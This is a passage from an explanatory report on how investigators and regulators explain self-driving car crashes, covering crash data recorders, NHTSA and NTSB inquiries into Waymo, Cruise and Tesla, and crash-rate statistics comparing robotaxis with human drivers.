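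Suppose the car in the Vallejo crash had saved all its data. To use invented figures, the log might show that the software first detected the man 2.4 seconds before impact, planned to continue at 70 mph for another second, and then commanded full braking. The car's deceleration would match that command, which would rule out a brake failure. The log would also rule out that the braking came from a late reaction by the driver.

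It still wouldn't explain why the software waited for that second. A learned planner computes

$$y_t = f_\theta(x_t, h_t, r_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the trajectory at time $t$, $x_t$ the sensor input, $h_t$ whatever the system has carried over from earlier moments, and $r_t$ any random numbers it used. The network's parameters are $\theta$. A complete log contains $x_t$, $h_t$, $r_t$ and $y_t$ for each moment. It establishes that this input led to this output, but the reason is in $f_\theta$, which training produced.

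In the Tempe crash, investigators could explain what the log showed because Uber's programmers had written a rule that discarded past positions. In an end-to-end network, the corresponding step might be spread over billions of parameters. Saving every activation would add very little, since engineers with the right version of the network and the exact inputs can usually recompute the activations but have difficulty interpreting them.

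A log also records only what happened. If the Vallejo driver took over 1.3 seconds before impact, the last trajectory would show what the software was planning then, but not what the car would have done, because the software would have made about a dozen more plans from images that no camera took. Engineers can calculate $f_\theta$ for an altered input, or continue the drive in a simulator, which has the weaknesses of replayed logs and rebuilt scenes. Both are experiments on the model, and an investigator who has only the log can't run them.

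Some log entries will accurately record the software's mistakes. Cruise's log recorded that the software had classified the impact as a side collision, although the woman had gone under the front of the car. So the software's list of detected objects can't replace the camera images. Investigators need the list and the images to tell whether the software failed to detect an object or the object wasn't visible.

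### Better recorders, and the objections

Two extra flags in the record, the simplest improvement, would have been enough to answer the question about Vallejo. One would show whether software commanded the braking, and the other whether it commanded the steering. They would take two bits per sample, or 50 bytes for 20 seconds at ten samples a second, and would reveal almost nothing private. They would need an accurate clock and a trigger that a collision with a pedestrian can set off. The UN working group has discussed data on driver assistance and separate triggers for collisions with people outside vehicles.

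A longer record would also help with driver assistance. Britain's transport ministry gave the working group an example from an NTSB investigation, in which the first alert to the driver lasted five seconds and the second eight. A five-second buffer would miss most of that sequence, including the start.

Industry's main objection is cost. NHTSA estimates that the longer US record costs from $0.87 a car if new software is enough to $2.20 if the car needs new hardware, or $13 million to $34 million a year across the fleet. Suppliers point to the backup power a recorder needs to finish writing after a crash cuts the electricity. Larger capacitors to supply that power can require a new circuit board, a new housing and perhaps new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replies that the change mostly requires minor software updates and a little memory.

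The estimates support the safety group on the size of the cost, but the manufacturers have a good argument about timing. Recorders are optional, so a company facing an expensive redesign could switch them off instead, and the carmakers' association told NHTSA that some might. NHTSA gave this risk as one reason for the delay, which it expects to save manufacturers $36 million to $90 million. It couldn't estimate how many lives better data would save. Requiring recorders, as Europe does, would prevent companies from switching them off.

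Camera data take up more storage. Eight cameras with 1.2 million pixels each, at two bytes per pixel and 30 images a second, produce 576 megabytes a second. Thirty seconds around a crash take up about 17 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card, while an hour takes up about 2,000 gigabytes. Compression greatly reduces the size, but the compressed images are no longer exactly what the network received. That difference could affect a rerun, because even mild noise shifted many of Alpamayo R1's plans. The sensible compromise is probably to keep uncompressed images only for short stretches, and only after a trigger.

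Suppliers are already worried about smaller amounts. CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European suppliers' association, warns that excessive data retention would inflate cloud storage costs and complicate the design of vehicles. This is a stronger objection to recording near misses than to recording crashes. With no impact to set off the recording, the car would need some other trigger, such as a short time to collision. In its simplest form, that is

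$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{rel}}},$$

the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing in on it. A car 15 metres behind another and approaching it at 10 m/s has 1.5 seconds. Such a trigger would save cases in which the software nearly hit someone, but a threshold of 1.5 seconds might also save a lot of ordinary city driving. The working group hasn't settled how to define a near miss, or whether storage should survive a fire.

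More recording also means more surveillance. In the United States, an event data recorder's contents belong to the car's owner or lessee, and the law lets others read them only under listed exceptions, including safety research that removes the owner's identity. An anonymous commenter asked NHTSA for clearer limits on third-party access. NHTSA answered that existing law is enough and that its rule doesn't require personally identifying data. That answer is fair for 20 seconds of speed and braking data, but it would be weak for video, which shows bystanders who have no rights over the owner's data.

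The IEEE group worries about tampering as well as privacy, because someone who reaches a car's diagnostic port after a crash could copy or delete the evidence. It proposes locking the data with encrypted keys but keeping it open to the owner and anyone with a legal exception. The people a car hits usually don't own it, so in a case like Benavides the lock would protect a victim only if the law gave the victim access to the data.

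Japan raised the problem of end-to-end systems in late 2026, when it proposed that the UN explore explainability as a basis for finding root causes, and perhaps amend Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The governments and companies Japan consulted agreed that root-cause analysis matters, but they also agreed that end-to-end systems should not be a special case. If a common rule required a list of detected objects, developers of a pure end-to-end system would have to add an output for it. As with Waymo's object list, the trajectory might not depend on that output.

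## What have official investigations been able to establish?

Companies hold most of the data that could explain a crash, but two US federal agencies can demand it. The agencies' published findings explain fairly well what the cars and people involved did and which safeguards were missing, but none explains why an end-to-end network produced a particular trajectory.

### Two agencies with different powers

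The NTSB looks for the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It can subpoena records and witnesses, but it can't order a recall or fine a company over a defect. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that transport companies typically adopt its recommendations anyway. Its inquiries are slow. The one into Waymo and school buses, which began in January 2026, could take 12 to 14 months, according to *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* (CBS News). Waymo is a formal party to that inquiry, so its engineers can help investigators understand the software, but this also means that the company under investigation helps establish the facts.

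NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Its defects office normally starts with a preliminary evaluation and may upgrade it to a deeper engineering analysis. If the office doubts that an earlier recall worked, it can open a recall query.

NHTSA's most useful tool for explaining a failure is the information request. In December 2025 it sent Waymo one, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), about cars that had passed stopped school buses. The request required all video of each incident, from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation until 30 seconds after it, along with video of any remote assistance. Waymo also had to provide the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, synchronized with the video, and briefly explain the software's decisions. If this material did not make the behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had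 to add views of anything else in perception or planning that had influenced it.

This is close to what Exponent had when it replayed the Cruise crash. A company that doesn't answer fully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies may still withhold privileged documents and ask NHTSA to keep business information confidential. If they can't answer a question, they have to explain why.

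### What companies must report

NHTSA learns of many crashes through a standing order that requires more than a hundred named companies to report them. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. The reporting deadlines run from when the company first hears of the crash, from any source.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) |
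|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag firing, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | No report | 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Less damage, but the car crashed alone or struck something | No report | Monthly |

The order applies if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash, or if someone tried to switch it on during that time. At 65 mph, a car travels almost 900 metres in 30 seconds. A report therefore doesn't establish that software was driving at impact or when the car began to go wrong.

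The order does not cover violations or near misses that don't result in a crash. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and plans to turn it into a permanent rule. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomes the decision to keep the order but objects that the new version no longer requires some reports and does little about under-reporting. The data also contain errors. According to NHTSA, some companies reported driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order.

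Cruise's engineers knew by the day after the San Francisco crash that the car had dragged a pedestrian, but the company's first reports to NHTSA described only the impact. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It then admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

NHTSA seems to have learned from this. When it requested information from Waymo, it defined a crash event to include what the car does after the collision, until it stops for good, and asked for video of all of it. Under the standing order, NHTSA relies more on the company, because a second movement like the Cruise car's would most naturally go in the report's narrative, which the company writes and can ask NHTSA to keep from the public.

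### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it. Nobody was hurt. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

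The human error happened in another state, and the evidence of it was in Waymo's messages. Anyone who saw only the bus's camera footage would have had good reason to blame the software, because the empty car had stopped correctly, then moved off while the lights were still flashing. Waymo had also issued a recall for exactly this behaviour a month earlier.

The wrong answer doesn't clear the software's designers, who had to decide how much one "No" should count. Suppose that the software was 90% sure that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the odds that the signals are active are

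$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.02}{0.98}\approx 0.18,$$

which is a probability of about 16%. It would be safer to ask a second agent, or just to wait until the bus moved. These figures are invented. The NTSB has not published how sure the software was, what the agent could see, or why the agent answered "No", and it has yet to name a probable cause.

### The recall and the later violations

NHTSA had opened its own inquiry in October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and down its far side, near students getting off. No crash had occurred, so the standing order would not have brought the incident to NHTSA's attention.

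Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in. Its software already had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes used these predictions to classify the car as blocking the bus, and moved the car on to make room. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed. In the Cruise crash, a car also left a safe position under a rule meant partly to keep traffic moving.

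This is quite informative about how two parts of the software interacted. But Waymo doesn't explain why the new method led the software to treat the car as blocking the bus, and it left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank.

Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote that it had recorded 19 violations, and asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that five of the violations happened in November after software updates. In one of these, a student was still in the road. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix, because the installation took 12 days.

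Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

The violations continued. By late January, the Austin district had counted 23 and Atlanta's schools nine, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Atlanta's count goes back to May 2025, and Waymo's explanation can't account for any cases that happened before the August release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault.

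On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI failures.

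NHTSA's statement is less damning than it sounds, because the period after the fix is much longer than the roughly nine weeks when the faulty version was in wide use. Suppose there were 10 incidents in those weeks and 15 in the next 30 weeks of school. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.5. Bot Mutiny reports that NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures. Waymo's reply is also incomplete, because a car can pass a school bus illegally without getting a citation.

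The January incident also shows that the later violations may have a different cause from the earlier ones. Waymo's fix stopped the car from prioritizing clearing the road, but it would not necessarily stop a car that had waited correctly from acting on a wrong answer. The fix could therefore have worked as intended and still left children at risk.

Waymo says its cars handle school buses better than human drivers, who it says used to commit over 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo how many its cars had encountered.

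### An "and/or" in a recall report

Stated causes can be much vaguer than the one for school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes Waymo's recall of 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into construction zones on freeways. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone.

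The first would be a planning failure and the second a perception failure. An engineer with the car's log could often tell them apart. Waymo had restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, and began resuming it on 25 June, so the company may well know which explanation applies to each car. The public can't tell from the form or from the remedy, which improves both recognition and priorities.

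### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car's behaviour needs little explanation, and the dispute is about whether it should have been going more slowly. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the collision using footage from the car's cameras and a school surveillance camera.

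Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was approaching at 17 mph. It braked, but hit her near its right headlight when she had nearly crossed in front of it from the left. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistance agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

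The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't give the speed at impact. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* puts it at under 6 mph and says that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Waymo's statement doesn't give the model's assumptions, but the description fits NIEON, a reference driver from Waymo's earlier research who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the hazard. Any such calculation needs a starting speed, a moment when the hazard becomes noticeable, a reaction time and a braking force. The phrase "the same situation" suggests that the human driver also starts at 17 mph.

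The gap between 6 and 14 mph then depends on a fraction of a second. If both drivers brake at 8 m/s², and the girl is the same distance ahead, the human has to start braking later by only

$$\Delta t=\frac{v_{14}^2-v_{6}^2}{2\,a\,v_{17}}=\frac{6.26^2-2.68^2}{2\times 8\times 7.60}\approx 0.26\ \text{s}.$$

Here $v_{14}$, $v_{6}$ and $v_{17}$ are the three speeds in metres per second, and $a$ is the deceleration. A computer could easily react a quarter of a second faster than an attentive person, so Waymo's figure is plausible.

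The starting speed matters even more. A driver who slows from 17 to 14 mph before the impact brakes for only about 1.2 metres. If that driver takes half a second to react, someone with the same reaction time driving at 10 mph would travel 1.6 metres less before braking, and so would have about 2.7 metres left. Stopping from 10 mph takes 1.25 metres, so the slower driver would not have hit her.

According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the car was cautious enough near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. It will also examine whether the car kept to posted speed limits and what it did after the impact. The limit where the car hit the child was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before that point, and the car had probably left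 it about two seconds before the impact. The car had just turned a corner, so it may have been accelerating and may have been below 15 mph inside the zone, but the published reports don't settle this.

Waymo's comparison sets a high standard for attention, because many real drivers near schools are looking at a phone or for a parking space. But it is lenient about speed, because it appears to take the car's own speed as given. The model can support the claim that the car braked well, but not that 17 mph was a sensible speed there. Neither agency has reached a conclusion about whether it was.

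### Teslas in poor visibility

NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla comes closest to examining an end-to-end system. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in which Full Self-Driving was in use and conditions such as glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The document that opened the analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine incidents, including one death, and six more that the agency still has to analyse.

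The alleged defect is in the function that should detect when the cameras' visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the function did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them Full Self-Driving had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

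The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla submitted its report almost seven months later. The day after submitting it, Tesla began to develop an update to the warning function. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. It would not necessarily have prevented those three, since an earlier warning helps only if the driver reacts in time. It would presumably have made no difference in the other six. When NHTSA closed the first phase, it still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

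The count of nine incidents may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes involving Full Self-Driving. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Dividing the nine incidents by the miles driven would therefore probably give a rate that is too low, by an unknown amount.

The latest official step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July with answers due by 12 August. The agency asks for the software version, logs, video and planned path in each crash. It also asks how many training examples contained fog, glare or dust, how often the warning function missed such conditions, and what threshold Tesla had set. As of early December, NHTSA does not seem to have announced a finding.

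If Tesla raised the threshold for warning the driver, that could explain some of the missing warnings, and engineers wouldn't need to interpret the network's activations to show it. Suppose the function gives each moment a score between 0 and 1 and warns the driver above 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would prevent many needless alerts, but the function would miss more cases of real glare. NHTSA asks Tesla about changes it made to reduce false detections and needless braking, and about any trade-offs. It also asks why Tesla changed one alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Nothing published so far shows that Tesla raised a threshold.

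The answers about training data would be harder to use. If only a few of the examples contained dust, that could plausibly explain why the system missed a dust cloud, but only retraining could confirm it. Even then, NHTSA would have explained why the warning failed, but not why the driving network failed to respond to the vehicle ahead. NHTSA has not published the software version in each of the nine crashes, so some may not have involved an end-to-end network.

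### What the public gets to read

Under the standing order, companies may ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was within the conditions the company designed the system for, and the narrative. NHTSA publishes the rest, including whether the system was engaged. The agency receives the full report, so redaction limits only what outsiders, such as journalists, researchers and victims' families, can find out.

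Even the redacted reports can show that driver assistance was engaged in a crash when news reports don't mention it. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed the grass median of a highway, hit a tree and collided with an oncoming SUV, killing its 68-year-old driver. Police described a driver who had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance. Tesla's report to NHTSA lists the car, a 2021 Model Y, as "Verified Engaged". *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) identified the crash in the federal data by matching it with news reports.

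In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further cases from an investigation of this kind. As both headlines suggest, readers can't tell from such records whether a car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, which are very different systems.

"Verified Engaged" does not establish that the software steered the Tesla off the road. The driver may have taken over some seconds earlier, or turned the wheel by accident. The police account does not rule the software out either. For the crash in Vallejo, a report of the same kind could confirm or contradict the driver's statement that Full Self-Driving was on, but it would probably not establish whether the driver or the software braked.

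Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some technical details from competitors, but they have less reason to hide the software version, particularly Tesla, which publishes release notes. If the version were public, outsiders could check whether crashes cluster after a particular release, as the school bus violations did after August 2025. The narrative is a harder case because it can describe how the software works, though NHTSA tells companies to mark only the specific passages that need protection.

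### How far the inquiries get

| Inquiry | Established so far | Unexplained or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 (NTSB, closed) | Sequence, programmed rules, an inattentive operator, weak supervision by Uber | Why the classifier kept changing its label |
| Austin, 2026 (NTSB, open) | Sequence and the agent's wrong answer | Why the agent answered "No", and the probable cause |
| School bus recall (NHTSA, open) | Most known incidents came after the fix | What caused them, and whether the fix was adequate |
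| Santa Monica, 2026 (both, open) | Paths, approach speed and braking | Whether the approach speed was appropriate |
| Tesla in poor visibility (NHTSA, open) | Missing or late warnings | Why the warnings failed, and how many crashes there were |

Investigators are best able to establish the order of events, what people did and whether a safeguard was missing. They can do this from video, logs and interviews, and a company can act on the findings without knowing what a network computed. For instance, Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes a possible school bus, whatever the reason for the first agent's mistake.

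None of these inquiries has publicly explained a decision inside an end-to-end network, partly because they have had little occasion to. Uber's system was modular, and Waymo's produces structured outputs that engineers can inspect. The agencies also don't need such an explanation to carry out their legal duties. NHTSA has to show that a defect creates an unreasonable risk, and the NTSB can name a missing safeguard or an inattentive operator as a cause.

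NHTSA also asked Waymo to explain each decision. A developer with a pure end-to-end system could respond to such a request with every image, trajectory and parameter, and still truthfully say that it can't explain why the network passed the bus. NHTSA's power to fine a company for withholding an explanation doesn't help if the company's engineers don't have one.

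## Must a failure be explained before the car can be called safe?

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. Three had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another had tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo answered that the construction zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but it paused freeway rides nationwide, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

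Waymo also estimates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance. That doesn't contradict the DMV, because the estimate covers only surface streets, and Waymo has not driven enough on freeways to make a comparison there. Even if it had, people would disagree about whether a low crash rate is enough to call a car safe. Some also want evidence that the company has corrected each serious failure, which is hard to provide if nobody knows the cause.

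### The case for letting crash rates decide

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless but quietly accept the deaths human drivers cause. Human drivers are opaque too. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour and never finds out how the learner's brain recognises a cyclist. After a crash, a driver can give a reason, but it may be a guess. If society lets people drive on these terms, it seems odd to demand more explanation of software that injures fewer people.

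Waiting also has a cost. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that deploying slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo's own figures give a rough idea of the stakes. Its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers, and in spring 2026 they drove roughly 4 million miles a week. Taking them off the road for ten weeks to explain one harmless failure would therefore lead to about 120 more injury crashes, if average human drivers replaced them mile for mile. (The replacement would be smaller in practice, because robotaxis drive some of their miles empty.)

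People can hold this view while admitting that the software is hard to understand. In MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*, Karl Iagnemma, founder of the automated taxi company nuTonomy, called an end-to-end network "a fairly inscrutable function". He also warned against concluding from a single accident that the developers were reckless.

### The case against relying on them

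Missy Cummings, an engineer who was NHTSA's senior safety adviser, argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that learned systems fail in ways that are extremely hard to predict. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus. Its model had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where this one ended, and had rejected lidar data showing the true position. A fleet could drive millions of miles among ordinary buses without revealing this weakness, then move to a city with articulated ones. Cummings wants regulators to set limits instead of leaving companies to police themselves, but she opposes a ban or even a pause.

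A crash rate is also a poor way to tell whether a repair worked. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software after the closed-lane incidents of May 2026 and had its cars back on freeways by the end of July. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies, 2026), citing the company's new recall filing, reports 11 more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision, so the crash rate would have been the same if the repair had worked perfectly. The violations after the school bus recall didn't affect the crash rate either.

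Then there is the shared software. Suppose that 1,000 human drivers pass a confusing row of cones, and each has a 1% chance of driving into the closed lane. About ten of them will. Now suppose that 1,000 robotaxis run the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the cones form a pattern it misreads. In 99 cases out of 100, every car passes and the record looks perfect. In the remaining case, all 1,000 drive in. The average is the same, but a clean record is much weaker evidence for the robotaxis, because the 1,000 cars amount to little more than one test of the pattern. (Real cars would vary somewhat, since each would see the cones from a slightly different position.)

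People who judge safety by crash rates can reply that a correct repair also reaches every car, whereas a driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. This is an advantage, but it depends on getting the repair right, and the closed lanes show how hard that can be. A crash rate also can't show who is responsible for a particular crash. Even if a fleet halves the number of deaths, some people will still be killed, and their families will want to know whether the car was at fault.

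### How driverless cars compare with human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million driverless miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes than the human benchmarks.

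Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its percentages imply that its cars were in 3 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 for human drivers. For crashes with any injury, the figures are 183 and about 1,024. A count as small as 3 could have been considerably different by chance, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes runs from 85% to 99%, assuming the human figure is exact.

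Kusano works for Waymo, so the most useful check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human-driven miles in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Teoh and colleagues have submitted the paper to a journal. A ratio below 1 in the table means Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

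| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that people would typically report to police | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo runs into the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car runs into the back of a Waymo | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
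| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The overall difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the figures for pedestrians and cyclists are almost uninformative on their own. Rear-end crashes deserve attention because unexplained braking would show up there. Cummings wrote that self-driving cars were hit from behind or hit others about twice as often as human drivers. The newer data contradict this for Waymo, though its smallest reductions are in rear-end crashes.

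Several choices affect the size of the gap. Teoh and colleagues used the companies' descriptions to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and kept only 22% of the 736 they examined. Yet the federal data recorded police involvement in 16% of the crashes they left out. Applying that percentage to Waymo's driverless crashes adds about 49 to the 64 they counted. Waymo's rate would then still be 44% below the human rate, instead of 68%.

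Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, gives another reason to be careful with such descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify, from the companies' accounts, which crashes people would have reported. The model rejected 46% of the crashes for which another field of the form named a police agency, because the account didn't mention the police.

Waymo raises the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Without that adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%.

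Driverless crashes also injure fewer people because some of the cars are empty. Jang found injuries in 28% of driverless crashes that met a severity threshold, and in 66% of comparable human crashes. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. This finding applies to the severity of crashes and doesn't reduce the difference in how often they happen. Waymo points out that airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which an airbag fires are also down by 82%.

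A more basic objection is that the average human driver is a low standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls it unlivable, and Teoh and colleagues write that beating it doesn't by itself make a car "safe", because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard, careful and competent human drivers, but nobody has the mileage data to calculate their crash rate. The age of the cars explains little of the difference between Waymo and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

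Even with all these objections, Waymo's cars are probably still much safer than human drivers on the streets where they drive. Those streets have no appreciable snow, and the comparisons leave out freeways. The comparisons also don't show whether other companies' cars are safer, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. IIHS's president, David Harkey, seems right to call the cars safer "on a limited scale" in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

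### Counting miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles are only just enough to study them. Suppose that a fleet has had none in $n$ miles. If its true death rate is $\lambda$ per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of such a clean record is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

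In the first half of 2026, American roads had 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a fleet would need

$$n = \frac{3}{1.02\times10^{-8}} \approx 294 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Using the rate for all of 2025, which NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts at 1.10, the answer is 273 million. To show that it is twice as safe, the fleet would need twice the distance.

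Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. The Los Angeles Times lists two fatal crashes involving them before then, one in San Francisco and one in Arizona. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in either.

The national rate is also the wrong comparison because it counts deaths, while a fleet's record counts how many of its cars were in fatal crashes. A crash between two cars adds one to each car's record. Teoh and colleagues' data allow a better comparison. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would be expected to have had about six by June, and there would be about a 6% chance of it having two or fewer. The evidence leans in Waymo's favour but doesn't reach the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Waymo says it has too few miles for a firm conclusion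 about deaths.

Software updates make this harder. Waymo mostly pools the miles from all its releases, as safety researchers often do with other technologies. If each release counted as a new driver, the count would restart with every update. At 4 million miles a week, collecting 294 million would take about 17 months. A release that lasted eight weeks would cover 32 million miles. Even without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 9.4 per 100 million miles, about nine times the national rate.

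Resetting the count completely after an update is too strict, because most of the software and its behaviour presumably stay the same, but pooling everything is too lenient, because retraining can remove some failures while adding others. Crashes that happen more often can provide some evidence about a single release. At Waymo's usual rate, a release would have about 21 injury crashes in 32 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the company would notice within weeks. A 20% increase would add only about four crashes, which could easily be chance.

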